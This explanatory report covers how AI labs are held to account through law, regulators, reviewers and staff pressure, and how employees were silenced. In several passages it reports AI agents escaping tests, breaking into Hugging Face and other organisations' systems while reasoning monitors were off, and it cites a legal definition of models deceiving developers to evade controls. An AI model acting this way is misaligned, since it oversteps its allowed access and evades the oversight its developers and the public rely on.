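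Whether to stop a test like this is a safety decision, so the directors' duty to consider only the mission should apply. But that duty concerns the reasons for a decision. If staff carried on because they honestly thought the risk was small, they made a mistake, but if they did so to keep a product launch on schedule, OpenAI may have broken its agreement, depending on who made the decision. The logs would be the same in either case, so an investigator would need minutes, messages or testimony. OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee the company's investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. *OpenAI Report Card* noted that California's attorney general has also opened an investigation.

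No attorney general has this kind of power over the other four labs, because none of them has a charity in control of it.

### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. OpenAI regarded the case as an attack by a competitor, since Musk also owned xAI. According to Fortune (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated in March 2025 that she would be inclined to stop OpenAI's business from leaving the nonprofit's control if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. Such a trust requires the recipient to use property for the specific public purpose for which it was given.

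Musk first needed standing, the legal right to bring the claim. OpenAI argued that a donor cannot enforce a charity's purpose, and that Musk had given his money through intermediaries anyway. Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. Courts have since allowed suits by trustees, donors who gave for a specific purpose, and others with a "special interest". In one case Rogers relied on, a foundation had paid for a professorship in heart surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, and sued when the university did not appoint a suitably qualified surgeon.

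An ordinary member of the public does not have standing to sue OpenAI over its promises, even if its mission is to benefit them. The courts deliberately limited standing to protect charities from harassing lawsuits.

The case also showed that a court can make a company disclose records that outsiders could not otherwise see. OpenAI had to hand over the private notes of its president, Greg Brockman. In November 2017, around the time OpenAI's leaders were assuring Musk of their commitment to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a business with a social purpose.)

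After a three-week trial, a nine-person jury decided unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. The jury took less than two hours. Its verdict was only advisory, but Rogers adopted it. Under the verdict form, jurors had to skip the other questions if they found the claims too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". He was right that the main question remains open, but time limits serve a purpose. By 2024 OpenAI had already raised billions of dollars on the basis of a structure it announced in 2019.

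Musk said he would appeal. Other parts of the case were unfinished, so his lawyers asked Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case to August 2026, reported that she had not yet issued one and that Musk had not appealed. A second phase of the case concerns competition law, including OpenAI's ties with Microsoft. Rogers has expressed doubts about those claims and sent all the unfinished disputes to mediation. A settlement could therefore end the case without any court deciding whether OpenAI kept its founding promise.

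### Shareholders in a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit stated in its charter. The statute does not specify how much weight to give each. If the directors were informed and had no personal stake in their decision, a court will accept it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it.

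If Anthropic's directors released a risky model because the revenue would pay for safety research, a judge would ask only whether a sensible director could have made that choice, not whether it was the best one for humanity. OpenAI's agreement with California is stricter because it forbids OpenAI's directors to weigh shareholders' returns at all on safety questions.

The company must also give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the standards it used to measure progress. It doesn't have to show the statement to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it. The nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, in The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, describes an annual report to shareholders and the public. OpenAI must produce one under its agreement with California, but Delaware's statute requires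 less. More importantly, Ebrahim points out that the board decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and only if they together hold enough shares. At a private company, they need 2% of its shares. CBS News reported OpenAI's value as $852 billion, so 2% would be worth about $17 billion. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, which a small fund or some of Anthropic's staff could hold.

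The public cannot sue, since under the statute directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Lawmakers had a practical reason for this limit. Without it, anyone in the world could sue a company that promised to benefit humanity. But the rule leaves enforcement to investors, who may well prefer that the company give the public less weight.

A Delaware public benefit corporation can also give up that status by a majority vote of its shareholders. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2024. Google DeepMind's parent company and Meta are ordinary corporations, so their missions create no duty of this kind.

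In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. "Any" is too strong, given the two releases that OpenAI's safety committee delayed, but her explanation that all three need enormous amounts of capital is persuasive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and investors supply the difference.

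### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic tried to solve this problem by giving power over its board to people who do not profit from the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The company's October 2026 filing to list its stock describes the arrangement, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026).

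Under the same filing, the seven co-founders hold a single special share, through their own holding company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost all matters other than those board seats. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so wouldn't reduce their voting control, because the votes belong to the special share. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

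The arrangement protects Anthropic equally well from shareholders who want it to take more risks for profit and from those who want it to take fewer. The trustees could replace most of the board if they thought it was neglecting the mission, which is a stronger power than any outsider has over Google or Meta. But the public does not choose the trustees and cannot remove them. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said existing trustees would elect future ones. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic's rules allow it to be amended.

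In Bovens' terms, the trust is a forum that can impose consequences on Anthropic's executives, but the trustees answer to almost nobody outside. How well this works depends heavily on how informed and independent the trustees are, and outsiders have little evidence about either.

### Investors and false statements

Investors can also sue under securities law, which prohibits companies from misleading people who buy their shares. To prove fraud, an investor has to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and that they lost money as a result.

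Most mission statements fail at the first two steps. Courts call vague, optimistic claims "puffery" and assume that no reasonable investor relies on them. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had promoted the company's ethics code and then resigned after breaching it. The court considered the code aspirational because it described how people ought to behave and did not guarantee that they would. Courts would probably treat a promise to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" the same way, since nobody could prove it false on the day an investor bought shares.

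A specific claim, such as a published injury rate, is different because investigators can recalculate the number. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had boasted of its safety record while publishing misleading injury rates. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed.

An AI lab could make the same kind of mistake. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If a company in that position had told investors that it monitored all its tests, they could check the statement against its records. Investors who bought shares in a public offering have an easier task if the prospectus contained a material falsehood, because they don't need to prove that the company intended to mislead them.

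Securities law therefore gives a lab some reason to keep its safety claims vague. It also compensates only investors. If a false safety claim harmed the public but the share price never fell, shareholders would have no loss to recover.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers, even if no investor has lost money. *OpenAI Report Card* noted that the agency ordered OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026 to hand over documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Unlike a journalist, the agency can ask a court to enforce its demands.

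### Regulators with a right to information

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written specifically for AI developers. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains the most computationally demanding models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it covers some claims that no investor relied on.

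Some information goes only to the state. California law requires developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models inside the company. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects some employees who report dangers. Only the attorney general can seek penalties.

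The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the attack. To its credit, OpenAI wrote to California's governor afterwards asking for a stronger law, with shutdown controls and independent audits.

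OpenAI's response to SB 53 also supports the worry that such laws encourage companies to promise less. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework remained in effect, but Not For Private Gain found that the new document omits several of the old one's commitments, including one to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. The new framework also mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, although the Hugging Face attack came from models under internal testing. California would find it harder to penalize OpenAI for breaking one of the omitted promises.

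Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

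In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December.

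The Commission may find that the AI Act does not cover the incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is debatable whether a test counts as real-world testing when an agent escapes by accident. If the companies win this argument, the EU will have the least power over unreleased models, which are also the models outsiders know least about.

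In the United States, the federal government has relied mostly on agreement. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives the deadlines that followed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check. A company that missed the deadline would embarrass itself and annoy the government, which is also a potential customer, but it would not have broken a law.

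### What an outside reviewer could confirm

A review by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, shows what an outsider can check when a company cooperates. Anthropic had said in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR examined the argument for this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026.

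METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability offers less protection with each new model, whereas good alignment may keep models safe as they become more capable.

METR could not confirm that the models were aligned. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had only the published report could not have discovered this.

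Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critical reviewer see this material and publish its conclusions. But METR cannot make Anthropic improve its monitoring, and Anthropic decides what reviewers see.

OpenAI has promised to go further and embed third-party assessors inside the company. So far the promise has little legal force. Neither SB 53 nor the agreement with California requires it, and the Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. *OpenAI Report Card* criticized the company's safety reforms in the autumn for being voluntary and said it had yet to show it was carrying them out. The promise would be easier to judge if OpenAI stated who the assessors are, which records they can open, and whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes.

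### Public pressure

People with no legal claim on a lab can still try to damage its reputation. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Its organisers also criticised the company for dropping its promise to pause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker were among the signatories. By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000.

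Anthropic had already defended dropping that promise in February, citing competition. The signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, which makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's complaint. But it contains a judgement about Anthropic's conduct and no new evidence from inside the company.

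## How have staff put pressure on their own companies?

Employees can put pressure on an AI lab by quitting. Most of the people who signed the November statement against Anthropic did not have that option, though they could embarrass the company. Since 2023, staff at AI labs have made one board reinstate a chief executive it had fired. They have had less success in campaigns over secrecy agreements, military contracts and the speed of AI development.

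### Where their leverage comes from

The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that few people know how to train the most capable models, and that the best of them can command billion-dollar pay packages. Losing them delays a lab's work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). A lab that lost a whole research team could fall behind by more than six weeks.

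Staff can also hurt a company by speaking out. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that labs fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. Employees also know things the public does not. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, independent researchers found further incidents that they said OpenAI had known about and kept quiet, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Any employee who knew of those incidents could have made OpenAI's silence much more damaging to the company by disclosing them.

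A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that employees' leverage over the company has never been "very direct". Staff point out a problem and try to make a controversial project so much trouble that the company drops it. That worked in 2018, when objections from Google's employees helped to persuade the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military. Google's withdrawal didn't stop the project, because other contractors took over the work.

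### What weakens it

Shares in the company give staff a reason to stay. Lovely recounts that DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what Google would do with their inventions. Google raised pay and stock awards for the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

Employees also lose leverage when the company can do without them. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that technology companies have laid off close to 400,000 people since 2025. DeepMind staff told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position. Top researchers are safer for now, but they are trying to build systems that can do their own jobs. In research published in June 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its codebase. Lovely concludes that AI workers' power is close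 to its peak, and that if they succeed in building such systems, they will lose that power before everyone else does.

Even a very worried employee may stay if they think their lab is the most careful one, because they expect that resigning would help a less careful lab get ahead. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause.

### The revolt at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. He returned after five days, and more business-minded directors replaced most of the old board.

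No other staff action at an AI lab has achieved so much so quickly. The threat was credible because so many people made it at once, and carrying it out would have left little of OpenAI to run. But the staff used their power against the board, which was supposed to hold the chief executive to account. Platformer notes that OpenAI's commercial prospects made employees' equity worth millions of dollars. Employees may also have thought that the board had treated Altman unfairly, so money need not have been their only motive. The revolt shows that powerful staff don't necessarily make a lab more accountable to the public.

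### The right to warn

The thirteen people who signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024 had far less power. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Quartz printed its four demands, which called on AI companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing critics through their vested equity;
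- provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- let current and former staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last demand is the most radical, but the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

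OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also created a hotline for anonymous concerns, though a company hotline meets only part of the second demand. OpenAI had already said it was removing some of the harsher terms from its agreements after the news site Vox exposed them in May, so the letter was not the only reason for that change.

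Platformer found the letter thin on specifics. In the accompanying press coverage, the only specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer acknowledged that the signatories' agreements may have stopped them from saying more. Readers therefore could not tell whether the critics had no evidence or were not free to share it, a problem the letter's demands were meant to solve.

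### Military work

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its models, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", that urged their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They suspected that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes them as saying that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

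The letter had just over 200 signatures on its first day. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon counted more than 450, and by May nearly 1,000 people at Google and over 100 at OpenAI had signed. These are large numbers for a protest but small shares of each workforce. The signers made up about 0.5% of the nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company and a little over 1% of OpenAI's staff of somewhat under 10,000.

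The letter did not stop the contracts. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Google later agreed to classified work for "any lawful use", though more than 600 of its employees had signed another letter against it. The companies assured staff that there were guardrails, but Lovely thinks these are easy to get round.

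The dispute made staff more organised. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, which the government had labelled a "supply-chain risk". In May, DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise. Unlike an open letter, a union can keep bargaining after the news coverage ends, and one researcher hoped it could win staff a place in ethics reviews or even on the board of Google's parent company.

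### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, staff from nearly a dozen companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Their one request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" such research. Reuters reported in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

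The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list from the first day as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison recorded that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August. One estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, was that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this estimate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

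The signatories included Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society", according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. Their published comments show that the wording had to accommodate a range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any new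 powers would not be "expansive or excessive".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement was softer than the situation deserved but thought a blunter one would have lost many of the important names. Mowshowitz is probably right, given how much the signatories' views differed.

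### A resignation and a coalition

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned from Anthropic, left the industry and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He said many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to win the race themselves because no one else would act responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

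Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time senior colleagues who were staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Both men were mainly describing future systems. Hubinger clarified that he thought the risk from present models was low (Financial Express, 2026, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*).

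Hubinger's estimate is not secret knowledge. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer was a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI. Coxon's colleagues added confirmation that people with access to a leading lab's unreleased work were not reassured by it.

Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. He promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing, but the executives were already under pressure from the Hugging Face attack and from their own staff. The Irish Times reported that Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. The companies worried that an agreement among themselves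 might break competition law.

On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the release of a new model and put off another model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. This partly confirmed an Axios report from the week before about staff fears.

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people considering leaving to also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Staying addresses a weakness in Coxon's approach, since an employee can resign only once and then loses access to the company. But the coalition's influence will depend on how many people join and what they are willing to do together, and the report of its launch gave no membership figures.

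### Who had to give something up

| Action | Who had to act | Support | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | OpenAI's board, by taking Altman back | Vast majority of staff | Altman returned and most directors left |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Labs, by giving up ways to silence critics | 13 current and former staff | OpenAI created a hotline and went on loosening its agreements |
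| We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 | Google and OpenAI, by refusing two military uses | About 1,100 staff | Both made deals with the Pentagon |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | The US government | 1,324 staff by 2 August | Two labs endorsed it; no new law by December |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Labs, by slowing the race | One person, then several colleagues in public | Two labs promised embedded evaluators |
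| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, 2026 | Labs, by keeping their safety commitments | Not reported | Too early to tell |

Employers agreed most readily when staff asked them to give up little. The 2023 revolt is only partly an exception, because although the directors lost their seats, the business kept its chief executive and its staff. In the military letter, about 0.5% of Google and OpenAI's combined workforce politely asked the companies to turn down a powerful customer, and that was not enough.

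*Pacing the Frontier* asked nothing of the signatories' employers, so the executives' signatures are hard to interpret. Those signatures do make the warning stronger evidence that the concern is real. Amodei can see all of Anthropic's internal results, and a slowdown could cost his company a lot of revenue. When he and OpenAI's chief scientist sign the same warning as junior engineers, nobody can dismiss it as the view of a few disgruntled employees.

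Those names also make the statement weaker as pressure on the labs, though. A statement Amodei signed himself cannot force him to concede anything. An Anthropic employee who adds their name below his also takes little risk, so the company's high share of signatures may partly reflect its leaders' approval. And people who support "tools" to pace AI could favor very different laws. Wiblin reports that Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill under which the government would need a court's approval to halt training, and each order would expire after 45 days. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for much more, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a new model to develop the next one.

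The signatures may still help staff later, because an employee who wants Anthropic to accept a strict law can now quote its chief executive.

So far, lawmakers and AI labs have each asked the other to act. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). By December, the labs had signed the voluntary White House accord and were asking Congress for binding rules, but there were still no new laws, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted.

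### Reasons for scepticism

Many of the critics have become rich from the companies they criticise. Their financial stake gives them a reason to keep quiet, so it counts in favour of their sincerity when they speak, although taking a salary and shares for building a technology they call deadly invites the suspicion that they don't quite believe it. Some have also given up money. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's confidentiality agreement, accepting the loss of his equity, and Coxon pledged in November to donate his, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The staff's financial stake is a stronger reason to doubt collective action. The 2023 revolt suggests that employees are most united when their own wealth is at risk, and outsiders should not expect the same unity in a cause that would lower the share price.

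Alarm can also work as advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. In *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Ghaffary (2026) describes a related suspicion that AI leaders want regulation that would benefit their own companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because start-ups, unlike large labs, could not absorb the fixed costs. That is a reasonable worry about how a law is designed, though safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

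Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". A warning's content helps to show whether it is one. Saying "our technology is astonishingly powerful" may attract investors, but saying "neither company is acting responsibly" is unlikely to help a company that is about to sell shares to the public. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is also poor publicity for the company. *Pacing the Frontier* is easier to suspect of being marketing, because its signatories praised AI's potential and blamed no company.

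Finally, these employees are a small, highly paid and unelected group, and some of their demands would override decisions by elected officials. Altman made this point about military contracts when he spoke of democratic norms, since an elected government wanted to use AI in ways it considered lawful. One answer is that engineers who refuse to build something are deciding what to do with their own labour, and the government can still find another supplier, as it did after Project Maven. This answer is weaker if staff at every leading lab refuse together, as the organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted.

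The objection that employees are unelected hardly applies to those who want to inform the public or have governments decide. Without these employees, the choices would mostly fall to executives, who are also unelected. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the public and policymakers can't make democratic decisions about AI without the necessary information. He wanted labs to disclose more about how they train their most capable models and use them internally.

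## What deters staff from speaking, and what happened to those who did?

An employee who makes that kind of information public without permission can lose their job and any unvested shares. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could also lose shares they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement to keep its information secret and not to criticise it. Vox, which obtained the papers, reported that these promises lasted for life, and that a former employee would break the agreement by admitting it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose all their vested equity.

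In a more typical severance deal, a company offers extra money for silence, and someone who turns it down keeps what they have earned. Under OpenAI's papers, an employee who wanted to stay free to speak risked losing pay they had already earned. Vox published further documents showing that OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales in which they could turn their shares into cash.

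The secrecy about the agreement misled people who had never signed it. When a safety researcher left quietly, outsiders could not tell whether she was satisfied with OpenAI or bound by a contract. Someone considering a job there could ask former staff about the company and hear no complaints, unaware that those staff had promised not to criticize it.

OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed but said it had never cancelled the shares of anyone who refused to sign, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. That was little help to people who had already left, because they had to decide based on the written terms.

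### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, which put his equity at risk. That equity made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI exodus*, and The New York Times put its value at roughly $1.7 million. By those figures, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000 of its $2 million. A colleague with the same equity and $10 million in other savings would have risked less than 15% of her wealth, so the threat was most serious for people who had not been rich before they joined.

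After refusing, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed earlier, so he could not reveal secrets. He risked $1.7 million for the right to say what he thought of the company. OpenAI's later assurances suggest that he would not have lost the money, but he could not have known that when he decided.

Kokotajlo soon used that right to complain that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of OpenAI's safety board. Microsoft denied this but later took back its denial, as Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, pointed out in a letter to Altman. So Kokotajlo was right, and under OpenAI's exit agreement he would have risked his equity by speaking up.

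### What OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew

Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause on vested equity and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and carried his signature, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers but kept the duty of confidentiality. It also released former staff from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had promised not to criticise them either.

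In July 2024 whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Senator Schatz's office noted in a letter that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI had such policies itself.

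Anthropic had also included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the online forum LessWrong in July 2024, after a critic accused the company of concealing them. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, that some agreements had been unclear on this point, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. This was a milder case than OpenAI's, because the complaint did not involve vested equity. But until then, outsiders who assumed that all former Anthropic staff were free to criticise the company would have been wrong.

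### How Meta enforced its agreement

Meta did enforce such a promise against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at the company, then called Facebook. She had signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused Meta's executives of misconduct, including in their dealings with China. Meta said the book mixed old claims with false accusations, and took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court.

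Within days of publication, an arbitrator issued an emergency order for her to stop promoting the book. The arbitrator found that she had probably broken her contract, but did not decide whether the book was true. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. Her agreement set damages of $50,000 for each breach, so twenty critical interviews could have cost her $1 million. Meta said in 2025 that she had not had to pay anything.

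Meta enforced Wynn-Williams's promise almost eight years after she made it. Her case is a reason to worry about old agreements that a lab has said it will not enforce but has not cancelled, even though she wrote mostly about a social network, not AI models. William Saunders had the same worry about OpenAI.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Even without these clauses, a company can dismiss people. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the team looking for ways to control superintelligent AI. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

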